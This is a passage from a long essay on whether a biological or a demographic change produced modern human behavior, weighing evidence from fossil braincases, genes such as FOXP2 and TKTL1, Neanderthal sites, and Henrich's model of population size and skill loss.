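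This criticism weakens both sides' arguments. If beads are not good evidence of symbolic thought, then beads from 142,000 years ago do not show that people had it by then. But it weakens Klein's and Tattersall's arguments more, because they rely mainly on the date of symbolic objects to date a change in the mind. The criticism also applies less to pictures. People can recognize a pig on a cave wall without knowing the painter's conventions, and whoever painted it could use marks on a rock to represent an animal that was not there.

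### The transition that remains

For these reasons, some researchers want to abandon the idea of behavioral modernity. Shea compares it to old stories in which a hero is suddenly transformed, and would instead study how much people's behavior varied. Meneganzin, in *The Fate of Behavioral Modernity* (2025), thinks this goes too far. As in her earlier paper with Currie, she would revise and perhaps rename the concept rather than drop it, because there is still a transition to explain. People lived differently 300,000 years ago than they did 30,000 years ago, and calling both ways of life "variable" does not explain how one led to the other.

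Meneganzin seems right about that, but Klein originally set out to explain a different transition. By 50,000 years ago people had been wearing beads for about 90,000 years and fitting tools with handles for much longer. The number of durable symbolic objects people made may have risen between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago. A new kind of brain is an unlikely cause of that increase, since people in Africa, the Levant and probably Indonesia had already made such objects. People could have made more ornaments because they gathered in larger groups, had more contact with strangers or adopted a new fashion for working ivory. The size of the increase will stay uncertain until archaeologists have searched Africa and southern Asia as thoroughly as France and Germany.

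## Whether brains and genes changed when behavior did

Klein inferred a change in the brain from artifacts alone. Skulls and DNA allow a more independent test. If a biological change caused modern behavior, it should have appeared shortly before that behavior, and everyone alive today should have inherited it.

Researchers estimate the size and shape of fossil brains from endocasts, which are casts of the inside of the skull. Advanced Science News' *First objective framework for decoding fossil brain imprints* (2026) reports that Antoine Balzeau and colleagues checked this method by using MRI to compare the brains of 75 living people with endocasts of the same people's skulls. Endocast volume closely followed brain volume. The brain's folds were harder to identify because they leave only short, broken marks on the bone, and about 12 percent of the marks matched no fold. Endocasts are therefore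 a good guide to brain size but a poorer one to surface detail, and they don't show the brain's internal wiring.

Brain size can easily be ruled out as the late change. *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) found that *Homo sapiens* brains were already within the present-day size range 300,000 years ago. Neanderthal brains were just as large, with volumes from 1,172 to 1,740 ml in the 25 adults that Tattersall lists.

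### A rounder braincase

Brain shape is a better candidate for a change that accompanied the change in behavior. People today have rounded braincases that bulge over the parietal lobes, toward the top and back of the head, and over the cerebellum, at the lower rear. Neanderthals and the people of Jebel Irhoud had long, low braincases. Neubauer and colleagues measured the endocasts of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* and found that the more recent ones were generally rounder. Only those less than 35,000 years old were as round as those of people today. They concluded that the modern shape evolved gradually and was complete between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

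That period includes Klein's date, but the sample has too large a gap to date the change more precisely. According to Science News' *Human brains rounded into shape over 200,000 years or more*, three of the skulls are from the earliest part of the species' history, four are 120,000 to 115,000 years old, and the other 13 are 36,000 to 8,000 years old. None comes from the nearly 80,000 years between the last two groups, when the braincase became fully round. These skulls would look the same whether the last of the rounding happened slowly or within a few thousand years at either end of the gap.

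It is also unclear whether rounder brains worked differently. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) explains that people use the parietal areas for planning, imagery, working memory and handling tools. The cerebellum contributes to language and social behavior as well as movement. But a region can change shape without changing what it does, as Neubauer accepts in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*. He suspects that function did change, because babies are born with fairly long braincases that become round within a few months, while brain connections are forming quickly. *The shape of the human language-ready brain* had already connected this early growth with language. The parietal and cerebellar regions expand relative to the rest of the brain in a human baby's first year, but not in a chimpanzee's.

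Another possibility is that the face reshaped the braincase. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, found a way to test this. A child's brain nearly stops growing at five or six, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. If early *Homo sapiens* had differently shaped brains, the difference should already be visible in their children, but if large faces stretched their skulls, it should appear only in adults.

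Zollikofer and colleagues restored the skulls of an adult and a six- or seven-year-old from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, and compared them with somewhat more recent skulls from Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel. The endocasts of the fossil children did not differ significantly from those of living children (P = 0.36), but those of the fossil adults did differ from those of living adults (P = 0.002). Across the whole sample, which included older species, brain size relative to face size accounted for 46 percent of the variation in endocast shape. The researchers conclude that the human brain has not evolved substantially in the past 200,000 years. They think adult skulls became rounder mainly because faces shrank, possibly as people's diets and ways of life changed.

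The test is ingenious, but it depends on three fossil children, whose endocasts lie at the edge of the range for living children. A modest difference in brain shape could easily have gone unnoticed. Neubauer had also objected to facial explanations because faces looked modern at Jebel Irhoud, long before braincases became round. But Zollikofer and colleagues found that faces have shrunk a great deal in the past 160,000 years while changing only moderately in shape. A face could therefore look modern and still be large enough to affect the skull behind it. The facial explanation seems at least as good as the neural one, although neither study could have detected new wiring that left the outside of the brain unchanged.

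Living people also vary in how round their braincases are, so geneticists can look for the genes involved. Molz, Eising and colleagues (2024), in *Imaging genomics reveals genetic architecture of the globular human braincase*, scored brain scans from nearly 34,000 people by where each fell between the average Neanderthal shape and the average modern one. They found 28 places in the genome that affect the score, mostly by very little. These genetic influences overlap weakly with those on reading and language skills (a correlation of 0.17) and not significantly with those on general cognitive performance. Some of the strongest overlaps were with the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, so fluid pressure may help shape the skull in early life. A smaller study, *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity*, had linked certain pieces of Neanderthal DNA to less rounded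 braincases in 4,468 Europeans. In the larger sample, the effects were in the same direction but not significant.

These results give little support to the idea that rounder brains are cleverer. They can't rule it out, because a mutation that everyone now carries would not contribute to differences between living people.

Natural selection may not have steadily favored the modern skull. In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) tested six models of evolution against skull measurements from eight groups of *Homo*. Models of random change and long-term stability fit the measurements better than models of steady selection for larger brains or smaller faces. With only eight groups, a short burst of selection in one of them would be hard to detect.

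### The rise and fall of FOXP2

For several years the leading genetic candidate for a late change was FOXP2, a gene that affects speech. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee's at two points, and in 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported signs of a selective sweep in the surrounding DNA. In a sweep, a useful variant spreads so fast that it carries neighboring DNA with it, which leaves an unusual pattern of variation. The pattern fades with time, so a clear one suggests a recent sweep. *Linkage Disequilibrium Extends Across Putative Selected Sites in FOXP2* recounts that the first estimate put the end of the sweep within the last 260,000 years, and that a later method suggested it began only 42,000 years ago.

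Two Neanderthals from Spain had both changes. If the sweep had been so recent, Neanderthals should have lacked at least one of them, as Hawks notes in *The FoxP2 protein sequence from Neandertals and Denisovans*. *The derived FOXP2 variant of modern humans was shared with Neandertals* concluded that the changes and the sweep were older than the last common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans.

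Some researchers then turned to the DNA that controls when and where the gene is active. Most living people have a version of one control region that Neanderthals lacked. *What is human language, when did it evolve* treats this as a hint that language arose after the two lineages split, probably by 200,000 to 150,000 years ago. However, *On the antiquity of language* points out that the older version still has a frequency of about 10 percent among Africans. Since people with either version can talk, the newer one can't be necessary for language.

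Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues later examined hundreds of genomes from around the world and found no recent selection on FOXP2 (*No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, 2018). They attributed the earlier signal of a sweep to the mix of people in the original sample. They don't dispute that FOXP2 matters for speech (*Overturning the hypothesis for how humans evolved language*, TheScienceBreaker). In mice, one of the two human amino acid changes alters how connections between neurons strengthen and weaken (*Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions unique to the human FOXP2*), but Neanderthals had that change too.

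The gene microcephalin, which helps control brain growth, briefly looked like another candidate. *The Microcephalin Ancestral Allele in a Neanderthal Individual* describes a group of variants that seemed to be only about 37,000 years old but had reached a worldwide frequency of 70 percent. They were much less common in Africa than in Eurasia. Many living people lack these variants, so the variants cannot explain abilities that all peoples share.

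### TKTL1, NOVA1 and the rest of the genome

Few stretches of DNA are both shared by all living people and absent from their extinct relatives. Schaefer, Shapiro and Green (2021), in *An ancestral recombination graph of human, Neanderthal, and Denisovan genomes*, estimated that 1.5 to 7 percent of the human genome is unique to modern humans. *On the antiquity of language* reports a similar pattern in the "human accelerated regions", stretches of DNA that changed in the human lineage after barely changing in other vertebrates. Neanderthals and Denisovans, an extinct Asian group related to Neanderthals, shared about 91 percent of these regions. Still, 1.5 percent of the genome is more than 40 million letters of DNA, which could include many important changes.

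One of these differences is in the gene TKTL1, whose protein typically differs by one amino acid between modern humans and Neanderthals. Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals*, put each version of the gene into developing mouse and ferret brains. The modern version led to more of a type of stem cell that produces neurons. The researchers also edited human cells to carry the Neanderthal version and grew them into organoids, small clumps of brain tissue. These organoids produced fewer of the stem cells and fewer neurons.

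Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023) objected in a published comment that some living people carry the Neanderthal version and have no obvious impairment. Pinson and colleagues replied that such people are rare and already known, and that their experiments concerned the developing brain. They left open how far the change affects an adult. That is a fair defense of the experiments, but it leaves the most interesting part of the claim undefended. If people can live ordinary modern lives with the Neanderthal version, the newer one may have helped brains to grow but can't have been indispensable to modern thought.

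NOVA1 mostly avoids this difficulty. The protein it encodes helps neurons edit the messages they copy from other genes. Almost everyone alive has a version that differs by one amino acid from that of Neanderthals, Denisovans and other mammals. Tajima and colleagues gave mice the human version (*A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, 2025). These mice called differently from ordinary mice, both as pups separated from their mothers and as adult males courting females.

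This is good evidence that the change affects the nervous system, but much weaker evidence that it affects language. Mice do not learn words or combine calls into sentences, and changes in many genes could alter their calls. Nearly everyone has the human version, which suggests that it is old, since a recent variant would have had to reach peoples who had long lived apart. NOVA1 may have contributed to speech without contributing to the ornaments and tools of 50,000 years ago.

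Searching for one decisive gene may be a mistake. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* suggests that many changes with small effects contributed to language. It reports signs of selection, after the split from Neanderthals, among ten genes linked to language impairment and dyslexia. This is closer to what Pinker expected than to a single lucky mutation, and it also fits Klein's later proposal that several genes came together. But FOXP2 shows how easily a sample can create the appearance of selection, and changes spread over more than half a million years would not explain a sudden change at the end of that period.

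### Dating language from population splits

Another approach dates language without identifying the genes behind it. All living peoples share the capacity for language, so it presumably existed before their ancestors first separated. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago* (Miyagawa et al., 2025) uses 15 genetic studies to date the first major split, between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and those of everyone else, to about 135,000 years ago.

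If Miyagawa and colleagues are right, the capacity for language is at least 85,000 years older than Klein's proposed change. It also predates the 100,000-year date that Bolhuis and colleagues give for language, though that date could still mark when people began to use an existing capacity. Miyagawa and colleagues think language came into wide social use around then.

The argument assumes that the capacity did not evolve twice and did not spread between populations after they split. The first assumption seems safe. The second is less safe, because African populations went on exchanging genes, and a very useful variant could have spread between them with only occasional interbreeding. Even if both assumptions hold, they show only that the capacity existed by 135,000 years ago at the latest, and it could be far older. *On the antiquity of language* uses the genetic similarities between modern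 humans and Neanderthals to argue that Neanderthals also used language, which would put its origin before the two lineages separated. That is plausible, but nobody knows enough about which genes language requires to confirm it from a genome.

### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA has also revived the possibility that minds kept evolving after farming began. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation*, Akbari and colleagues (2024) studied 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years and 6,510 people from recent times. They looked for genetic variants that had become steadily more or less common, and found 347 places in the genome where selection was very likely. Variants now associated with higher intelligence test scores, more years of schooling and higher household income had become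 more common.

Geneticists measure such trends with polygenic scores. They estimate how strongly each of many variants is associated with a trait in living people, then add up the estimates for the variants a person carries. Scores for schooling explain only part of the difference between people, and they can reflect family background as well as biology. They are also less accurate in populations unlike the one they were developed in. Schools did not exist in the Neolithic, so selection presumably acted on something else that these variants influence, perhaps health or temperament. Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear which traits were useful in the past.

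If the finding holds up, it weakens Renfrew's claim that innate abilities have hardly changed since people left Africa. It does much less to explain farming or cities. The data come from only one of the regions where farming arose, and they have no bearing on what happened 50,000 years ago.

### What Neanderthals could do

Neanderthals are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much biology mattered. Their lineage had been largely separate from ours for hundreds of thousands of years, and they kept the long, low braincase. If modern behavior required a rounded brain or a gene unique to modern humans, Neanderthals should not have shown it.

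Some Neanderthal technology was demanding. Neanderthals glued stone tools to handles with birch tar. Discovering the tar need not have taken much thought, since small amounts can collect on a stone beside burning bark. But in *Production method of the Königsaue birch tar documents cumulative culture in Neanderthals*, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) compared two lumps from Germany with tar they had made in several ways, and the closest matches came from bark heated underground with very little air. The maker can't watch the tar form underground, and Schmidt and colleagues argue that this method developed from simpler ones. If so, Neanderthals had cumulative culture, although two lumps are little evidence about a whole species.

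Other finds have no obvious practical purpose. About 176,000 years ago, early Neanderthals apparently built ring-shaped structures in Bruniquel Cave in France, according to *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*. In northern Italy, Neanderthals collected a fossil seashell, probably from more than 100 kilometers away, and left it in Fumane Cave at least 45,000 years ago. Peresani, Vanhaeren and colleagues (2013), in *An Ochered Fossil Marine Shell From the Mousterian of Fumane Cave, Italy*, found a dark red substance in tiny pits on the shell's surface and think somebody smeared pigment over the whole outside.

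Stone tools do not neatly separate Neanderthals from *Homo sapiens* either. Archaeologists had often treated the Nubian Levallois method, a way of shaping a stone core before striking off a point, as a sign of *Homo sapiens*. *Nubian Levallois technology associated with southernmost Neanderthals* reports the method at Shukbah Cave in the Levant, where the only identified human fossil is a Neanderthal child's molar.

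### Üçağızlı II Cave

The most direct comparison comes from a cave on the Mediterranean coast of Türkiye, just north of Syria. *Long-term cultural continuity across the Neanderthal–modern human sequence at Üçağızlı II Cave* (Baykara, Turan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neanderthals lived there from about 77,000 to 59,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* from about 59,000 to 47,000 years ago. The only human remains are teeth and part of a jaw, but the internal structure of the teeth differs between the two groups. The excavators dated the sediment by measuring how long ago its mineral grains were last exposed to sunlight.

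The change of species made little difference to life in the cave. Both groups hunted wild goats, fallow deer, roe deer and wild boar, and made similar Middle Paleolithic tools with flint from the same local sources. Both also brought back shells of a small sea snail, *Columbella rustica*, that has almost no food value. Live Science's *Neanderthals and modern humans may have shared culture 59,000 years ago* reports 29 of these shells from successive layers. Some have holes, as if for stringing, and somebody in the Neanderthal period deliberately heated one, which changed its color.

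Living in the same hills easily explains why both groups hunted the same goats, but it is harder to explain why they collected the same kind of shell. Baykara told Mogensen (2026), in *Did our human ancestors and Neanderthals share a common culture?*, that many other kinds of shell were available, and that researchers had thought only modern humans collected this one. It remains uncertain whether either group wore the shells as ornaments.

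Baykara and colleagues suspect that the groups met in the region and learned from each other. They have not shown that the groups occupied the cave at the same time, and Baykara concedes in Smithsonian magazine's *Our Ancestors Loved Shell Trinkets, Just Like Neanderthals* that they can't yet prove direct contact. The two groups could also have inherited similar habits from a common source, or interbred. Tinshemet Cave in Israel shows a similar overlap in behavior from about 130,000 to 80,000 years ago. At Mandrin Cave in France, by contrast, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* seem to have alternated without culture carrying over from one group to the next. So shared traditions may have been specific to the Levant and its surroundings.

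Klein's defenders can accommodate Üçağızlı II, because he had always said that *Homo sapiens* behaved much like Neanderthals until about 50,000 years ago, and the cave's last layers are only slightly younger than that. The cave is a greater problem for theories that date the decisive biological change to the origin of *Homo sapiens*, because they have to explain why the change made so little visible difference for so long. *A common culture of cave dwellers* (Popular Archaeology, 2026), an announcement from Kyoto University, suggests that the cave's occupants may have been close relatives of the founders of all living populations outside Africa, or survivors of an earlier migration. If they were close relatives of those founders, then people very like the ancestors of today's Europeans, Asians and Australians were living much as Neanderthals did.

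### Did Neanderthals think differently?

Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* could have made similar tools without having identical minds. The case that their abilities differed relies partly on brain anatomy. Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues made this case in the most detail in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* (2018). They averaged MRI scans of 1,185 living people into a standard brain, then digitally stretched it to fit the skulls of four Neanderthals and four early *Homo sapiens*. Total brain volume did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the cerebellum was smaller in the Neanderthals, at 12.7 percent of the volume of the cerebrum (the main part of the brain), compared with 13.5 percent in early *Homo sapiens*.

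Kochiyama and colleagues found that living people with a larger cerebellum for their brain size tend to do better on tests of attention, mental flexibility, language and memory. They suggest that Neanderthals may have been less able to adapt and invent. However, they had only four skulls from each group, and they assumed that a Neanderthal brain was arranged like a stretched modern one. Their early *Homo sapiens* sample includes skulls from Skhul and Qafzeh that are around 100,000 years old. If a larger cerebellum gave people an advantage, they had it tens of thousands of years before the Upper Paleolithic.

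Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, measured the same 13 brain regions in living people from China and the United States. In nine regions, the two modern groups differed by more than Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* had. They estimate that the Neanderthal differences imply a gap in cognitive ability of at most 0.14 standard deviations. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a gap of that size would mean that a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about 54 percent of the time.

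This is a strong reply to the argument from anatomy, but it does not show that Neanderthals thought as modern humans do. Schoenemann says in Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* that brain anatomy and cognition are only very weakly correlated. If so, comparing brain volumes can't prove whether the two groups thought alike. The estimate also assumes that the relationship between anatomy and ability in living people held for Neanderthals, a separate lineage. Neanderthals may have differed in wiring, chemistry, or how they learned, none of which would appear on an endocast. Archaeologists have searched Europe thoroughly, but no Neanderthal site has produced anything like the ivory figures and painted animals that *Homo sapiens* later made.

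Schoenemann and colleagues think population size explains the Neanderthals' disappearance better than intelligence does, since they may have been absorbed through interbreeding with more numerous newcomers. Small numbers could also help explain why Neanderthals left so little art. Their genomes contain much less variation than those of living people, which suggests they lived in small and often isolated groups. Such groups have fewer inventors and can easily lose skills, as the Polar Inuit did. But if *Homo sapiens* were slightly better at finding food or cooperating with strangers, that difference in ability could be one reason there were more of them.

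## Whether population size and contact can drive technology by themselves

The suggestion that Neanderthals left little art because they lived in small, isolated groups assumes that the number of people who learn from one another can raise or lower a society's technology even if their brains stay the same. If so, culture could have produced at least part of the jump without genetic change. Otherwise, supporters of the cultural view need another explanation for why technology developed quickly in some periods and hardly at all in others.

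### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004) turned the claim into a short formula in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. It could describe, for example, a group of N adults who make fishing nets, where every learner tries to copy the best netmaker. Most fall short because watching people work reveals only part of what they know, but a few do better than the best netmaker through luck or experiment. The copying loss, α, is the gap between the best netmaker's skill and the copiers' most common skill level. The spread, β, measures how much the copiers' skills vary.

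Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good performers. In such a curve the average lies βε above the peak, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The best of N people will typically lie about β(ε + ln N) above the peak. The best netmaker is therefore better than the average one by β ln N, which is what the next generation would gain if everyone copied perfectly. In practice the average copier falls short of the best netmaker by α − βε. Subtracting this loss from the gain gives the change from one generation to the next:

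Change in average skill = β ln N − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill holds steady when ln N = α/β − ε, so a group needs e^(α/β − ε) learners to maintain it. A smaller group gradually gets worse at the skill, and a larger one keeps improving. The ratio α/β is high for skills that are hard to copy.

| α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
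|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 | +2.9β | +1.5β |
| 7 | about 620 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

Each step up in difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the skill with a ratio of 8 starts to decay, while the two easier ones keep improving, but more slowly. Each extra person adds less as a group grows, because every doubling adds the same 0.69β.

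If α and β stay fixed, the formula implies that a group that is too small loses the same amount of skill every generation, with no lower limit. Henrich supposes that people instead give up the difficult tool for an easier one, and that the decline stops when they reach a tool that a group of their size can maintain.

### Tasmania's shrinking toolkit

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, over land that the sea began to cover between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The Tasmanians then lived apart from the mainland, across some 200 kilometers of water, until Europeans arrived. By then their whole toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. People across the strait had nearly all of the items in the Tasmanian toolkit and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, several kinds of net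 and canoes of sewn bark.

The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians once made more kinds of tools. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Some of them were probably for making warm clothes, which Tasmanians lacked when Europeans arrived. Fish bones disappear from sites all over the island by 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Stone tools, meanwhile, became slightly finer. Henrich's model allows for both loss and improvement. He estimates that a population of 4,000 would have included about 800 to 1,000 people who could learn a given craft from one another.

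Some archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians had no use for the missing things, because seals and seabirds made fishing unnecessary or because grease and ochre protected people from the weather better than clothes. Henrich answers by pointing to the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived on similar food even farther south. They fished with nets, lines and barbed spears, wore sewn capes and moccasins, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger populations to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland and tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging groups.

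Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, read the Tasmanian record differently. They say that bone points are the only kind of artifact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. People who no longer made them still wove baskets, built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mined ochre and knew many songs and dances. Under the model, a shrinking group should lose its hardest skills first, so losing an easy one while keeping harder ones counts against it. It is also uncertain whether Tasmanians once fished, as Henrich acknowledges, because the fish bones may have come from the guts of seals. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to pull along while swimming beside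 them.

This is a strong objection to the popular story that Tasmanian technology declined across the board. But bone points may have mattered as part of a harder skill, such as making fitted clothes. Even if the Tasmanians never had most of the missing tools, the contrast with the mainland still fits the model, because a small pool of learners should also gain new tools more slowly. The bigger weakness is that nobody has measured α/β for these tools. By the formula, a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 destroys only skills with a ratio between about 7.5 and 8.9. Bone tools may have been in that range, but the main evidence is that they disappeared.

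### Losing the experts

The Polar Inuit, who lost their kayaks and bows after an epidemic, are a clearer case of loss because they took up both again as soon as migrants reintroduced them. But the formula describes skills that decay a little in every generation, whereas the Polar Inuit apparently lost theirs because the people who had them died within a short time. This can easily happen when only a few members of a small group know a craft.

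This resembles what Henrich calls cultural drift, in which a small group loses a technique by chance because too few learners take it up. He doubts that drift explains Tasmania, since people there had thousands of years to reinvent useful things and spread them again. In his model, somebody may reinvent a lost tool many times, but it never lasts because each round of copying does more damage than so few experts can repair. The Polar Inuit went without kayaks for only about 40 years, so we can't tell from their history which explanation applies. It does show that contact can quickly restore what a small group has failed to recover by itself.

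Similar losses seem to have happened in the Pacific. The Torres Islanders of northern Vanuatu must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century they had only flimsy bamboo catamarans that were useless for fishing. Henrich admits that the evidence from these islands is too thin to favor any model.

### Whom people copy

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. In their simulations, a larger population has no advantage if children copy only a parent of the same sex, or if people copy whatever is most common. If people copy at random, a larger population helps only within a certain range. They argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, so the model does not describe the people whose history it is supposed to explain.

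Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already dealt with this. If people copy the best performer a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes at p times the rate the formula gives. But the number of learners at which skill holds steady is the same for any p above zero.

That reply is less decisive than it looks, because its calculation assumes that children who copy their parents become, on average, as skilled as their parents. This is why skill never changes when p is zero. If copying a parent lost as much skill as copying an expert, everyone would suffer the loss, but only some would gain from having an expert to copy. Under that assumption, with people copying their parents half the time and the rest of the derivation unchanged, a skill with a ratio of 8 would need about 2.8 million learners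 instead of 1,670. The truth is probably between these versions, since parents have years to correct a child's mistakes.

Henrich and colleagues have the better evidence on how foragers learn. The Aka of central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys also learn from great elephant hunters. The Aka have also adopted the crossbow, which arrived too recently for parents to have handed it down. The anthropologist Robert Aunger, who studied food taboos in the Congo Basin, found that adults' taboos did not match those of their parents. People seem to learn from their families first and then revise what they learned if they meet someone clearly better, which is more likely in a large, well-connected population.

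Another disputed assumption is that people abandon a skill when they get worse at it. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group whose nets used to bring in 100 fish a day and now bring in 90. Its members could practice more, eat something else or accept the smaller catch. This objection is reasonable for nets, but some tools stop working entirely when people lose one skill. Henrich and colleagues point out that people who forget how to make bowstrings have no working bows, and their knowledge of arrows becomes useless.

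The effect of population size may also depend on what makes a skill complex. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, modeled tools whose parts depend on one another, so that a mistake in one part can spoil several. If a tool has 50 parts and learners miscopy each part one time in a hundred, about 40 percent of copies contain a mistake. Populations of 500 generally did better than populations of 10 when tools were simple, but this advantage became inconsistent as complexity rose. Good designs then rarely survived copying, and good performers no longer stood out. Henrich and colleagues answer that the advantage returns if learners can identify the best performer, and that many of the simulated errors were large enough to make learning almost random. This is a fair answer, but it makes the effect of population size depend heavily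 on how well people recognize expertise.

The exact shape of the curve matters much less. In an earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen replaced the lopsided curve with an ordinary bell curve and still found that a shrinking population loses complex skills, though somewhat less readily.

### Ancient populations

In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas applied a version of the model to modern behavior. In their simulation, people learned from a parent and then perhaps from someone more skilled, and groups exchanged migrants. Skill built up when groups were denser or when people moved between them more. The researchers used mitochondrial DNA from living people to estimate when each region reached the population density of Europe at the start of the Upper Paleolithic. These dates matched the appearance of modern behavior fairly well in some regions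 but poorly in southern, central and northern Asia. If the idea is right, modern behavior could appear without a new mutation once enough people were in contact with one another. The idea would also help explain why innovations in Africa came and went.

Vaesen and colleagues cite a later study of many parts of the genome, which suggests instead that the African population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, the period in which Powell and colleagues place the transition there. The study also suggests that Europe's population was at a low point when the Upper Paleolithic began. In South Africa, Klein and colleagues found no association between larger populations and either the scattered innovations of the Middle Stone Age or the start of the Later Stone Age.

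Henrich and colleagues reply that genetic estimates don't separate a population's size from its structure. A population divided into isolated groups keeps more genetic variety overall, so it can look larger than it was, although isolation should make its technology poorer. This gives good reason to distrust the later estimates, but it also weakens the original match, which relied on the same kind of evidence. Powell and colleagues tried to limit the problem by relying only on estimates from regions where people seem to have mixed freely. Their explanation remains possible, and better estimates of ancient population sizes would have to come from evidence other than the DNA of living people.

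### Counting tools and people

Researchers can test the idea more directly on recent societies, where they can count both tools and people. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied 10 fishing and farming societies in Oceania and found that the larger ones had more complex fishing gear. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found a similar pattern in the food-getting tools of 40 farming and herding societies (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013).

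The idea fits hunter-gatherers less well, according to the review of conflicting results in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*. Vaesen and colleagues list eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Only two, by Kline and Boyd and by Collard and colleagues, favored population size. Four others found that only environmental risk mattered, which is roughly the danger that food will run short, and a fifth found that both risk and mobility did. Risk is a plausible cause, because people who may starve after a failed hunt have reason to make more elaborate gear. But some tests, including the one on farmers and herders, have not supported it.

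Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies measured the wrong population. The theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, which may be far larger than the community counted in a census. One study treated nine groups of Shoshone in western North America as separate populations, though Shoshone groups married one another and held rituals together. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California shared a shell currency. They compare this approach to counting the kinds of tools in American cities of different sizes, where even a small city would be expected to have hammers.

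Many of the population figures also look unreliable. Henrich and colleagues checked 15 groups for which good counts exist, and the source behind most of the negative studies matched those counts for only one group. It gives 360 people for one Yokuts group that another researcher put at 3,900. Several of the studies reused much of the same data, so the six negative results are not independent.

These faults could hide a real effect, but they are not evidence that one exists. Supporters could answer every negative result by saying that the true pool of learners was larger, so they need a way to measure the pool before they look at the tools. That will be difficult because, according to *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, the effective size of a population depends on who copies whom and on the shape of the social network, as well as on the number of people. It can be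 much smaller than the census count if many people copy the same person.

Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the positive studies checked for the effect of specialization. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, and a full-time smith can master harder techniques than someone who also has to farm. Henrich and colleagues regard specialization as partly a result of growing knowledge, since it lets a society hold more knowledge than one person can learn. That is probably right, but it makes the effect of population size alone harder to determine.

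Languages may provide a cleaner test, because climate and the danger of hunger affect vocabulary less than they affect hunting gear. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of Polynesia in which larger populations gained basic words faster and smaller ones lost them faster. But words are much easier to copy than canoes, so the study provides little evidence about difficult skills.

### Group-size experiments

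Laboratory experiments let researchers control how many people share information. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) showed groups of volunteers how to make a simple tool with a low reward and a complex one with a higher reward but a greater risk of failure. As Henrich and colleagues describe it, small groups were much more likely to revert to the simple tool and lose the ability to use the complex one. Volunteers could see how well others had done and choose whom to copy. Group size mattered even though they did not always copy the best performer. Other teams have found that larger groups also do better at tasks such as tying knots.

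Larger groups do not always develop better technology. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Of these three groups, only those who saw one person's work made planes that flew farther over successive generations. Those who saw more planes had better designs available, but may have had too much to remember. People who worked alone improved about as much as those who saw one person's work, so trial and error may be enough to master paper planes. If so, making paper planes is a poor stand-in for skills that nobody could invent alone.

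### Contact between groups

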